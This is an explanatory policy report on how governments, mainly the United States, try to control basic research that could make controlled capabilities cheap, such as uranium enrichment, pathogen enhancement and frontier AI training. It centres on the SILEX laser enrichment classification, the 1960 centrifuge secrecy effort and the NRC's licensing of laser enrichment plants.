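# How governments oversee basic research that could make a controlled capability cheap

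## Why basic research is hard to control before it becomes dangerous

Governments restrict some activities because of the harm they could do. Enriching uranium and altering dangerous pathogens are old examples, and training the most capable AI models may become a new one. Such restrictions usually work because the activity needs rare materials or expensive machines, so few people can attempt it and a regulator can watch them. But a basic research result in physics, mathematics, biology or computer science may be harmless in itself, useful for many other purposes, and still make a restricted activity much cheaper ten or twenty years later. Since the 1940s, governments, especially that of the United States, have looked for ways to oversee such research without stopping science.

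A *controlled capability* is something a state restricts because of the harm it could do. *Upstream research* comes several steps before a controlled capability, has other uses, and has an uncertain link to harm. A *control point* is a scarce material, machine or step where a state can apply its checks.

In the nuclear field, the capability is uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235, slightly for reactor fuel and greatly for a bomb. Governments control enrichment plants and the specialised machines inside them. Research on how atoms and molecules absorb laser light takes place before those controls apply. Chemists use it every day, but it also opened a new route to enrichment. In virology, the capability is making a pathogen more contagious or more deadly, and governments control high-containment laboratories and stocks of dangerous agents. Research on how influenza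 viruses pass from one species to another comes before that stage, and health agencies need it to spot the next pandemic.

In AI, the capability is training the most capable models. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that training one such model takes 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips. A handful of factories make nearly all the best chips, so the chips are the control point. The upstream research is on training methods that need less computation. Cryptography fits this pattern least well. The capability is reading messages that someone else has encrypted, and the upstream research is number theory, because much modern encryption is safe only while certain problems about whole numbers stay hard to solve. But codebreaking needs skilled people and computers, which are widely available, so there is hardly any control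 point. Governments have instead placed checks on publication and on the export of encryption products.

### What distance does to the odds

Each step between a result and a harm adds other possible uses, more people who could continue the work, and another chance of failure. Suppose four things must happen before a laboratory finding yields a cheap route to a controlled capability. Other researchers must confirm the finding; someone must turn it into a method that suits the restricted purpose; the method must work at a useful scale; and it must cost less than the existing route. If each step has a 50% chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the chance that all four succeed is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, or about 6%. A state that restricted sixteen such findings would, on average, stop one harmful result and burden fifteen harmless ones.

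The chance that all four steps succeed depends heavily on the chance assumed for each. It is about 6% at 50% a step, 41% at 80%, and under 0.2% at 20%, and for new research nobody can say which assumption is right. A state that waits can judge better, since at 50% a step the overall chance rises to 25% after two successes and 50% after three, but by then more people know the work. Control is also harder when several lines of research could produce the same capability. If ten independent lines each have about a 6% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 48%, and blocking one lowers it only to about 44%.

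Medicine has figures on how often promising basic research leads to an application. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis 2006) reports on 101 articles, published in top basic-science journals between 1979 and 1983, that clearly promised a major clinical use. By 2003, 27 of the technologies had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one favourable trial. Although the discoverers themselves had named the application, only five technologies were in licensed use when Ioannidis wrote, and only one was in wide use. These rates do not carry over directly to weapons, because nobody has to prove a weapon safe for patients.

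Basic research feeds into applications more often than its reputation suggests. Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017) describes how Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations among nearly 5 million US patents and 32 million scientific papers. Of the papers that had at least one citation, 80% connected to a later patent, typically within 20 years where the link was indirect. A chain of citations is weak evidence that the patent depended on the paper. But if four in five cited papers connect to some invention, regulators can't pick out the dangerous ones by looking for a possible application. Asking the researchers may not help much either, because universities and nonprofit institutions wrote nearly 80% of the papers that patents cited directly, while the patents came largely from companies.

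### The argument for acting early

The case for upstream control has a clear logic even so, and concern about AI has revived it. Barnett argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research as well as on chips. Spelled out for any field, the argument has five premises:

1. The result would sharply lower the cost of the capability.
2. Existing control points would then fail.
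3. Experts can recognise such results in advance.
4. Restriction would delay them materially.
5. The delay is worth the lost benefits.

All five have to hold, and each has a serious objection against it.

A published result is often the easiest part of a capability to obtain. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), a National Academies study of leaks of American technology to the Soviet Union, found that published basic science rarely had a direct military application. Practical know-how mattered more, and people learn it by working for a long time beside those who have it, seldom from a paper. The need for know-how is a real barrier in enrichment and, to some degree, in virology, but it is less of a barrier in software. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), developers can put a better training algorithm directly into their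 next training run.

Some control points may have failed already. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied how twenty countries developed gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that most enrichment plants use. According to MIT News, Kemp found that existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped past programmes from developing them. If so, limiting laser research protects a barrier that a determined state can already get around by other means. A cheaper method may also bring its own control point. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) points out that many AI ideas do well in small experiments and badly in large ones, so anyone trying to push the frontier still needs a lot of computing power and is easier to detect. The premise is most convincing in extreme cases, such as Barnett's example of a single consumer chip powerful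 enough, given good enough algorithms, to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Recognising dangerous results in advance is probably the hardest requirement to meet. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the classic account of why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a society could control it easily but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, regulators began to clean up car exhaust only after millions of cars were on the road and whole industries were committed to them.

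Basic research comes at the earliest stage of Collingridge's sequence, when people know least about where it will lead. Kellogg Insight gives the example of a heat-loving microbe from Yellowstone, one of whose proteins later helped scientists develop tools for cloning genes. A security reviewer reading the original microbiology would have had no reason to flag it. The National Academies' *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) declined to list future threats, although its committee knew readers hoped for such a list. It explained that no committee could make a formal risk assessment of how people might exploit such fast-moving technologies.

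*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, tests Collingridge's dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and treats it as real but less disabling than its starkest versions suggest. Research is an odd case on this account. Scientists know least about the risk when they are disturbing a natural process for the first time, yet control is unusually strong because governments pay for much of the work, the researchers form small, close networks, and a moratorium is possible. Early work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, went ahead after a pause and under tighter laboratory rules. No disaster followed, though according to the article this may have been luck. The article also places AI among the technologies that are too diffuse and loosely defined for regulators to target well, which suggests that the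 reassurance from biology may not extend to AI.

Collingridge thought some control was possible, and the remedies that Genus and Stirling draw from his 1980 book include keeping options open and choosing paths that people can correct later. Barnett similarly advises governments to take fairly undemanding steps on AI now that keep later restraint possible, since nobody may be able to tell when the point of no return has come. Keeping options open is a better argument for restricting research than any claim to foresight, because a state can lift a restriction that turns out to be needless, but nobody can take back a published method.

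How much a restriction delays research depends on people outside its reach. The Academies' panel doubted that controls could protect sensitive information for long, because the Soviets were determined to get it and it could leak through many other channels, some of them outside US jurisdiction. Governments may also be unable to enforce restrictions at home when the research takes few resources. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two prominent AI models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight top-end chips provide, which is too little for any known method to detect reliably. A temporary delay can still be useful if someone uses it to negotiate a treaty or build a defence, and a few years might be enough for either.

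The last premise concerns the harm done by restricting research, much of which falls on the country that imposes the restriction. The Academies' panel expected secrecy to drive good researchers out of the affected fields and to leave errors uncorrected. It preferred "security by accomplishment", or staying ahead by doing better science. As its main example, the panel wrote that the free circulation of information about transistors in the early 1950s greatly stimulated the American electronics and computer industries and led to their dominance. But the panel was weighing the harms of secrecy against the gradual loss of a military lead. It is much less clear that the benefits of openness outweigh the risks for research on a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

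The benefits of this research differ just as widely. Cheaper uranium enrichment would save consumers little, because enrichment accounts for at most about 5% of the cost of electricity, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The encryption that protects ordinary banking, however, depends on number theory.

The 1982 panel turned its own version of this reasoning into a rule for universities. It wanted no restriction of any kind on a piece of research unless the technology met four conditions together:

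- It was developing rapidly, with a short time from basic science to application.
- It had identifiable direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit.
- The United States was the only source, or the other possible sources were friendly nations with equally secure controls.

Basic research fails this test almost by definition, because its applications are neither close nor certain. Anyone who wants to control it has to argue that the 1982 rule sets the wrong threshold, for instance because the harm is much larger than any the panel considered.

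### The tools

States have five main instruments for the purpose:

- Classification makes information secret by law and bars everyone without authorisation from seeing it.
- Export control requires a government licence before anyone sends listed goods or technical information abroad, or in some cases shares the information with a foreigner at home.
- Prepublication review has researchers show a manuscript or finding to an authority before they make it public, either by agreement or under a contract.
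- Funding conditions oblige whoever accepts public research money to follow the funder's rules on what to study, how, and what to report.
- Licensing forbids people to build or run a facility, or to handle a material, without a permit.

Licensing mostly applies late, at the control point, when the danger is easier to judge. The other instruments can apply to earlier research, but there they conflict with the habits of open science and, in the United States, with constitutional protection for speech. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the US government generally encourages researchers to publish basic work and manages the spread of information only where it has the authority to do so. Its ability to control research therefore depends largely on who paid for the work and where it took place.

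### Three cases

Cryptography has the purest upstream research, since a new result may be entirely mathematical. The US government has tried to treat publishing such research as a form of export, and has also asked researchers to cooperate. By 1982 the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, had an arrangement under which researchers voluntarily sent it manuscripts and it could negotiate changes. The National Academies panel thought this arrangement was unlikely to suit most other fields.

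Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or enhanced properties. Much of it is routine, and the policy dispute concerns the part that could make an agent more dangerous. Public alarm grew out of experiments that showed how to make the H5N1 bird flu virus more contagious, as WRVO's *Efforts To Prevent Misuse Of Biomedical Research Fall Short* (2017) recounts. Regulators have tried to define dangerous research by the outcome a scientist can reasonably expect, so the policy depends entirely on predicting results before the research is done.

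Laser enrichment has moved furthest from laboratory research towards industrial use. The US government classified its best-known form, SILEX, even though a private company developed it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences described the costs and risks of laser enrichment, including the spread of nuclear weapons, as "potentially significant but extremely hard to evaluate". The technology has since reached the point at which it is controlled, the licensing of a plant. On 1 December 2026, World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) reported that the US regulator had authorised Global Laser Enrichment to build and operate a plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The review took 16 months and ended two months ahead of schedule, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Licenses World’s First Commercial Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant*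 (2026).

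## Information that is legally secret from its creation: the SILEX classification

The US government could classify SILEX, which a private Australian company had invented, because American law treats nuclear information differently from almost any other kind. Ordinary national security information becomes secret only when an authorised official decides that it needs protection, and the official may do this only if the government owns, produced or controls the information. Presidents set these rules by executive order. Nuclear information is instead covered by a statute that makes it secret before any official has looked at it.

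### Restricted Data

Congress created the category in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft of the bill would have restricted technical information about atomic energy and left basic science unrestricted. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and news of Soviet atomic spying in early 1946 made them more cautious. The final Act controlled nearly all information about atomic energy.

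The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced it and is still in force. Its definition of Restricted Data takes in "all data concerning" three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, meaning plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium
- the use of special nuclear material to produce energy

Because enrichment produces special nuclear material, all data about enrichment are Restricted Data unless officials have declassified them or moved them to another category.

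The definition of Restricted Data applies regardless of who produced the information, where, or with whose money. Information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment of its creation, hence the name "born secret" or "born classified". Quist points out that, strictly speaking, the government can only remove information from the category, not add it. Private people may produce Restricted Data, but they may not pass it to anyone without authorisation, and an inventor without a security clearance could in theory lose the right to possess the invention. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a citizen who sketches a weapon design on a napkin, which the government could then hypothetically claim.

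According to Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the government asserts national security control over private information under only one other law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which concerns patent applications. No court has settled whether born secrecy is constitutional. The closest a court came was in 1979, when the government won a preliminary injunction against *The Progressive* magazine and then dropped the case.

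### How information leaves the category

Under the 1946 Act, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then ran the US nuclear programme, could release Restricted Data only if publication would not adversely affect national security. By 1954 Congress wanted American companies to build power reactors, so it relaxed this strict test to allow release if publication would not pose "undue risk", and told the Commission to review its secrets continuously. The Department of Energy has since taken over that review.

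Under the current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify information, so a fact can be publicly available and still legally secret. People with access to Restricted Data may not confirm whether something in the open literature is accurate.

Declassification can be slow, and outsiders sometimes prompt it. In 2008 the department released figures on how the capacity of American centrifuges had grown in the 1960s. Aftergood (2012) notes in *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department* that the department did so partly because Kemp, whose study of national centrifuge programmes was discussed earlier, had researched the subject independently. Aftergood thinks the department's procedure is well designed but calls the judgement it relies on "inevitably subjective", since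 it depends on how officials assess technology and politics at the time.

Private companies can also do research using enrichment data that remain secret. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976) sets the terms for the two older methods, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. The company must be American and free of foreign control. It must report to the department every quarter, open its equipment and data to inspection, and license its inventions to the government at reasonable royalties. It may share any Restricted Data it develops only with people the department has approved.

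### SILEX from 1992 to 2001

Michael Goldsworthy and Horst Struve of Silex Systems developed the SILEX process at Lucas Heights in Sydney from 1992. In 1996 the company licensed it to the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which ran the American enrichment plants. William Bennett, a USEC vice president, called the process promising but "still at an early stage of development" (Photonics Online, February 2000).

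The two companies could not simply exchange everything they knew. The existing nuclear agreement between the United States and Australia, from 1979, did not allow either side to transfer Restricted Data or other sensitive nuclear technology to the other. The governments therefore negotiated a new agreement for this one process, as Clinton (1999) explained in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the Australia-United States Peaceful Nuclear Technology Transfer*. They signed it on 28 October 1999. (Silex's own history dates it to May 2000, probably because it took effect then.)

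The *Agreement for Cooperation between Australia and the United States of America* contains the American definition of Restricted Data almost word for word. In notes exchanged on the day they signed, the two governments agreed that it would apply to information Australia had already sent to the United States if they later determined that the information was Restricted Data. So the negotiators were preparing for classification about twenty months before it happened.

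On 26 June 2001, the Department of Energy announced that it had classified some privately produced information about SILEX, a new way of enriching uranium, as Restricted Data (Secrecy News, 26 June 2001). This was the first case under a 1998 regulation, which the department had adopted after public interest groups criticised the whole idea of classifying private work. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make such a decision, personally and in writing, and the department must then publish a notice in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

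The public thus learned of the decision and which process it concerned. Officials told Secrecy News that SILEX could help someone enrich uranium for weapons as well as for power plants, which is true of every enrichment method. The part of the notice that the newsletter quoted does not identify which information had become secret, or why the department acted in 2001, nine years after the work began. The regulation does not require such an explanation. A notice need not reveal any details, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security. The public can check that a senior official took responsibility for the decision, but it does not have the information to judge whether the decision was right.

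Nobody with an interest in the technology objected to the classification. A department official called the process "non-adversarial" and said the owners would not contest it. They had good commercial reasons to agree, since USEC was the likely customer and could use the technology only under American nuclear law. The case is therefore weak evidence of what the government can do to an unwilling inventor under the doctrine.

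### Earlier cases

The US government has classified at least one other private invention in this way, although people often describe SILEX as the only one. FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* called it "the only known case", and Secrecy News repeated the claim before publishing a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification, knew offhand of at least one other case, which involved a technology similar to atomic vapour laser isotope separation, another laser method. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that officials had also treated some of the laser fusion work of a private company, KMS Fusion, as classified in the early 1970s.

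Both men were speaking from memory, and neither gave a full account, so the number of such cases remains unknown. But the record supports the general point that the government had been doing this for decades with less publicity, and SILEX was new because the public heard about it at the time. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. In the mid-to-late 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on centrifuges, although it had earlier given them permits, and all four complied. In 1972 the Commission published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to report to it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification.

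### Australia's part

The American definition of Restricted Data has no geographical limit, and Quist reads the 1954 Act as implying that even foreign nuclear information is covered. But the United States could not enforce that reading in a Sydney laboratory. The classification of SILEX was effective there because Australia had its own controls.

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO, 2015) lists an "authority to communicate information" that Silex Systems has held since 8 November 2000, more than seven months before the American notice. According to ASNO's *Output 1.2*, Australia also requires permits for enrichment research and for patent attorneys who handle the technology. ASNO staff were still inspecting Silex in May 2022. Silex says that both governments classified the technology in June 2001.

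In return, the agreement gave Australia a ban on any military use of SILEX technology or material made with it. Clinton told Congress that the ban covered American nuclear weapons and naval reactors, and that the Department of Energy would have to keep other enrichment methods available for them. The agreement also limits Australia, allowing research and development there but no enrichment plant unless the two governments amend it.

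Silex can still publish a good deal about its process. Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology* names the inventors, explains the general principle and the grades of fuel that a plant could make, and reports that the process reached a recognised stage of technical readiness in October 2025. The company also promises higher efficiency and lower costs than centrifuges offer, but outsiders cannot easily test these claims because the relevant details are secret. Some technical discussion has also come out through official channels. For example, FAS pointed readers to an unclassified paper on the process from Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory.

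### The centrifuge request of 1960

The United States had tried once before to classify foreign enrichment research, on a larger scale and with less control over the outcome. By the late 1950s, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing gas centrifuges for commercial use and treating the work as ordinary science. The Atomic Energy Commission could classify American centrifuge research, but in February 1960 one of its officials warned that open German work could undo "any classification action the Commission might take".

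That month a contractor, Union Carbide, reported that a country could build a small secret centrifuge plant without great difficulty. It estimated that this would take five years for a highly industrialized country such as Sweden and about eight for a country with little industry, which would also need foreign help. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015) describes the diplomacy. In July 1960 American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London. They asked the West Germans and the Dutch to classify new developments in centrifuge technology and to control exports, and they offered an American guide to what should be secret. They did not try to recall the large amount of information that was already public. The Germans had published widely on how gas flows in a centrifuge and how to link machines together. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, thought unpublished practical know-how might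 be the key to restricting the technology.

The Germans objected that secrecy would make it look as if they had a weapons programme, which treaties forbade, and that under the relevant law they could not classify their research if the British or Dutch left similar work open. They agreed anyway and announced their decision in October 1960. The Dutch followed in early 1961. The arrangement was an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement", and in 1965 the Germans were still refusing to make it formal.

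The request also drew attention to what it was meant to hide. A trade journal accurately reported the talks within weeks, and in October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported on their front pages that there was a cheaper way to make a nuclear bomb. John McCone, the Commission's chairman, had told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but that "it is worth trying".

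Union Carbide's 1964 estimates suggest that secrecy could delay another country's centrifuge program by roughly two or three years. The company estimated that a highly industrial country would need eight years to build a small plant on its own, or five if it knew something of American progress. For a middling group that included Brazil and India, the figures were about nine years and seven. A third group, which included Pakistan, could not develop centrifuges alone, but might do so in about nine years with technical advisers, imported equipment and knowledge of American developments, according to the summary in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

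Centrifuges did spread, and Pakistan's route was close to the one the analysts had described. In the mid-1970s the metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole designs from the Dutch plant of Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company. Pakistan bought much of the equipment abroad through secret networks, and Khan's organisation later supplied Iran and North Korea. Secrecy may have delayed this, since Khan would not have needed to steal designs that anyone could read. But other evidence suggests that secrecy would not have delayed a determined state for long. In the early 1960s a Union Carbide team of no more than 15 people, working from a simple Soviet design, had a linked set of centrifuges running within 15 months.

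Conditions were more favourable for controlling SILEX than they were in the 1960 case. One company held the SILEX know-how and wanted access to the American market, and a treaty bound both governments. In 1960, several national programmes already had the know-how, and much of the science was in print.

### Recognising danger in advance

Officials have never applied born secrecy literally. If all nuclear data were secret from the start, officials would not need to pick out dangerous research early, which nobody can do. Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, however, new information that fits the definition counts as secret only until the department's director of classification has assessed it. The director may keep it secret only if its release could reasonably be expected to cause undue risk. To judge this, the director considers how widely known the information already is and how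 far it would help another state or a terrorist group, and weighs this against the benefits of publication for public debate and the economy. If there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.

Quist found an earlier version of this rule legally awkward. If Congress has already made the data secret, an official who declines to classify them is really declassifying them, and Quist doubted that the Act let the director of classification do this. The awkwardness is hard to avoid, because a category broad enough to cover every dangerous result also covers many harmless ones, and someone then has to sort them. Copying the doctrine for AI algorithms would require the same sorting.

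The regulation lists starting presumptions for deciding what is classified. Basic science, including mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, is generally unclassified, as are general descriptions of how nuclear materials are made. Details of the critical steps or components are generally classified. This is close to the line that Congress failed to draw in 1946, and it leaves most upstream research unclassified.

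The timing of past decisions fits that pattern. The Commission's 1972 notice asked researchers to come forward once they had demonstrated a separation process, by which time its use was obvious. The department acted on SILEX after an enrichment company had taken a licence and two governments had signed a treaty. American officials became alarmed about centrifuges after a working machine existed. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe had helped to develop it as a prisoner in the Soviet Union and then reproduced it in an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. Officials judged the danger correctly in 1960, when they were assessing engineering rather than basic research.

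Experts did worse when they had to guess which enrichment method would matter. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, abandoned centrifuges because they kept breaking down. In the early years of the Soviet programme, one of the Germans working in it said that nobody could expect centrifuges to work on an industrial scale. In 1961 a chemist at Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, dismissed electromagnetic separation as too unattractive for anyone seeking a weapon, but in the 1980s Iraq made it the main method of its bomb programme.

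The best evidence that scientists can recognise danger early comes from before the law existed. In 1940, physicists in the United States held back several papers on fission without a government order. One reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. But fission was a very unusual case of basic research, because many physicists saw the possibility of a bomb within months of the discovery, and those same physicists were writing the papers.

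## Whether a licence should weigh the spread of a technology: laser enrichment plants

When a company applies to build an enrichment plant, the purpose of its technology is already clear, but the plant's effect on other countries is still hard to judge. A *proliferation assessment* is a judgement of whether building a plant at home would make the capability easier to obtain elsewhere. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American enrichment plants, has refused to require one.

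The NRC reviews the plant itself and may not license one that would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. The NRC's *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) describes the checks. Staff examine the guards and barriers, the vetting of employees, and the protection of classified information and computer networks. The operator must also account for its uranium closely enough to detect theft or unauthorised enrichment. As of 2013, every applicant had agreed to enrich to no more than 10% uranium-235, well below the 20% threshold for highly enriched uranium.

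These rules limit proliferation by keeping material, equipment and secrets on the site. They don't stop a foreign government from starting its own programme after it reads in the news that the plant works, because that government has taken nothing from the site.

### The physicists' petition

The American Physical Society (APS) began pressing for a wider review in 2010. Physics World's *US physicists call for change in nuclear licensing* (2010) reported that the society feared smaller, more efficient ways of enriching uranium would make proliferation more likely. That November, Francis Slakey petitioned the NRC on the society's behalf to add one sentence to its rules. Applications to build an enrichment plant or a reprocessing plant, which recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel, would have to include an assessment of the proliferation risks.

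The NRC's *Francis Slakey on Behalf of the American Physical Society; Receipt of Petition* (2010) summarises the complaint. Matters relevant to proliferation were scattered across a licence application, so any overall view of them emerged only as a "net effect" of the process. The APS wanted applicants to answer at least these questions:

- Could someone easily alter the design to divert nuclear material?
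- Could someone build and run such a plant without being detected?
- Does the technology need unique parts that governments could track, and whose purchase would reveal a plant?

The NRC received 2,389 responses. Nearly all supported the petition, and two letters opposed it. Most of the responses were identical emails, so the total is better evidence of an organised campaign than of expert agreement.

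The NRC licensed a laser enrichment plant in September 2012, while the petition was pending. A month later its staff recommended refusing the petition, according to *Addressing Proliferation Concerns within the Existing NRC Regulatory Framework*, and the Commissioners agreed in May 2013.

The NRC's main reason was that a company has no access to intelligence about which states are seeking enrichment technology, so its assessment would be of little use. This is a good objection to having the applicant write the assessment, and the applicant also has an obvious interest in a favourable answer. But it is a weaker objection to having an assessment at all, since the APS had suggested that NRC staff could review the company's work together with agencies that have the intelligence.

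The NRC also argued that weighing proliferation was a job for others, since the President and Congress set policy on it and the State Department carries that policy out with the Energy Department and other agencies. Supporters of the petition pointed out that in the 1970s the United States had refrained from using plutonium fuel at home because of the example it might set abroad. The NRC replied that a president, not a regulator, had made that decision.

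The NRC wrote that whether a licence might show the world that a technology is feasible "is not a consideration" in its licensing. The staff's draft had called this an invalid legal ground for denying a licence, but the Commissioners removed that wording, as recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2013), a memo on their decision. The final text describes the NRC's practice and leaves open what the law would allow. The NRC also wrote that the Atomic Energy Act does not require a proliferation assessment, but it did not claim that the Act forbids one.

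The Commissioners made some concessions. They told staff to check periodically that the rules were robust enough for technologies the NRC had never licensed. They also suggested that companies might consider the society's questions when designing a plant, although the NRC did not need to review the answers. The memo noted that the NRC's regulations and guidance rarely used the word "proliferation" and never defined it.

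### Wilmington and Paducah

In 2012 the NRC licensed a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, that was to use SILEX. The applicant, Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), then belonged to General Electric, Hitachi and Cameco, a Canadian uranium company. GLE had been developing the process in a smaller facility in Wilmington, known as the test loop, and in June 2009 it applied for a licence for a full-scale plant.

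GLE never built the Wilmington plant. In April 2016 General Electric and Hitachi announced that they wanted to leave the venture, citing changed priorities and a difficult market, according to the NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment Facility Licensing*. GLE terminated the licence on 5 January 2021 as part of a sale that left Silex Systems with 51% of the company and Cameco with 49%. The NRC's *Global Laser Enrichment (GLE)* adds that the test loop continued to operate under a separate licence. So commercial problems ended the project, and it provides no evidence on whether a working plant attracts imitators.

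GLE already had plans for another plant in Paducah, Kentucky, where the Energy Department stores depleted uranium from an old enrichment plant. The department had agreed in November 2016 to sell GLE some of that uranium. Under its new owners, GLE filed its environmental report on 13 June 2025 and its safety analysis on 27 June, and the NRC accepted the application for review on 4 August. On 6 March 2026 the NRC (2026) announced that anyone whose interests the licence might affect could petition for a hearing.

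The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, petitioned in May for a federal hearing on GLE's licence request. WKMS's *Kentucky environmental group petitions for federal hearing on GLE's nuclear license request* (2026) reports two main objections. The group doubted that the Energy Department had legal authority to sell the depleted uranium, and it argued that the NRC's environmental review relied on generic rather than site-specific data. Neither objection concerned the spread of the technology. Operle's *Ky. environmental group appealing petition to halt Global Laser Enrichment licensing process* (2026) reports that the group's bid to halt the licensing process failed and that by August it was appealing.

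In October the NRC published its final environmental statement, which recommended a licence. At the time, Silex expected the licence in early 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulatory milestone for US laser enrichment plant* (2026), but the NRC issued it at the end of November 2026. Silex says the licence allows enrichment up to 8%. GLE has begun preparing the site but has not yet made a final investment decision, World Nuclear News reports. *The US Finally Has a New Uranium Enrichment Plant on the Way* (Lee, 2026) reports that the plant will begin operating in 2030 if all goes as planned.

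The NRC found that GLE had met its requirements for safety, security, environmental protection and safeguards, which are the accounting and inspections that guard against diversion of nuclear material. None of these requirements covers the plant's effect on others who might copy the technology.

One commenter on the 2010 petition accused the NRC of a double standard, saying that it discussed national security when this favoured a licence and ruled the subject out of scope when it did not. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, later said in announcing the Paducah licence that strengthening the American fuel cycle "is essential to our national security". His remark lends the complaint some support, although a press release is not the legal basis for a decision.

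### Would a working plant help imitators?

Critics argue first that a plant, simply by operating, shows others that laser enrichment works. The APS argued that commercial success might itself attract states that want weapons. One commenter thought that GLE's progress from a test loop to a larger plant would clearly signal that the technology works. This is plausible. Developing an enrichment method is risky partly because nobody knows whether it will succeed, and experts have often guessed wrong about which method would. A running plant removes much of that doubt for everyone, however well its owner protects the design.

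The NRC replied that licensing a technology at home would not necessarily cause other countries to develop it, because political will, expertise, money and treaty obligations also matter. But the critics only had to show that a working plant made imitation more likely.

A better reply is that much of the information is already public. GLE completed a large-scale demonstration in 2025 and publicised it. The Paducah plant would add evidence about cost and reliability over years of operation, which matters most to commercial buyers, but a state that wants a bomb may care much less about cost. One commenter argued that the risk depends on feasibility, not commercial viability, and another argued that even an inefficient pilot plant could be dangerous. If they are right, the test loop already revealed the most important fact, that the technology is feasible, and a review when a full-scale plant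 is licensed comes too late to keep that fact from imitators.

The critics also argue that laser plants could be small and hard to detect. An APS study group warned that some new technologies could be "game changers" for this reason and gave laser enrichment as an example. The NRC answered that it knew of no enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect, and pointed out that the Wilmington plant would have needed nearly 100 acres. But a plant that supplies power stations has to be large, so its size is weak evidence of how small a secret plant could be. The NRC also expected laser plants to leave distinctive traces in the environment. This would be more relevant to finding a secret plant, but the NRC did not present it as a tested result.

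The National Interest's *Is America About to Launch a New Wave of Nuclear Proliferation?* (2013) quotes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, as calling its experience of laser enrichment "very limited". No declared laser plant was then operating under its safeguards, and the United States had left GLE's laser development areas off the list of sites open to the agency. NRC staff were working with the Energy Department to find out whether international inspectors could do useful work at a laser plant without seeing anything classified. Keeping the design secret may therefore make it harder for inspectors to learn what to look for elsewhere.

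Defenders of the technology think imitators would face serious obstacles even if they knew it worked, starting with the secrecy of the design. Critics reply that an insider could steal the design, as A. Q. Khan's theft from Urenco shows. One opponent of the petition called Khan a poor example, because American intelligence knew what he was doing, and he was able to continue because of politics, not a lack of technical controls.

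Much of the equipment may also be custom-made. According to The National Interest, an order for a part that only SILEX uses would raise suspicion, even if the buyer had obtained the plans. Such orders are most likely to expose someone who copies SILEX closely and buys from suppliers that report suspicious orders.

The defenders also argue that a state has easier ways to enrich uranium. GLE commissioned a proliferation assessment but has not published it. An expert who read it wrote that, according to the assessment, SILEX is much harder to master than centrifuges, and this is the greatest barrier to its spread. If so, few states capable of using SILEX would need it, which fits Kemp's finding that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

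But the assessment is weak evidence for such an important claim. Three of its seven pages were biographies of its authors. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, called a four-page analysis "insulting" and compared it with an Energy Department assessment of nearly two hundred pages on an earlier nuclear energy plan. GLE did not submit its assessment to the NRC, which did not consider it in the Wilmington decision.

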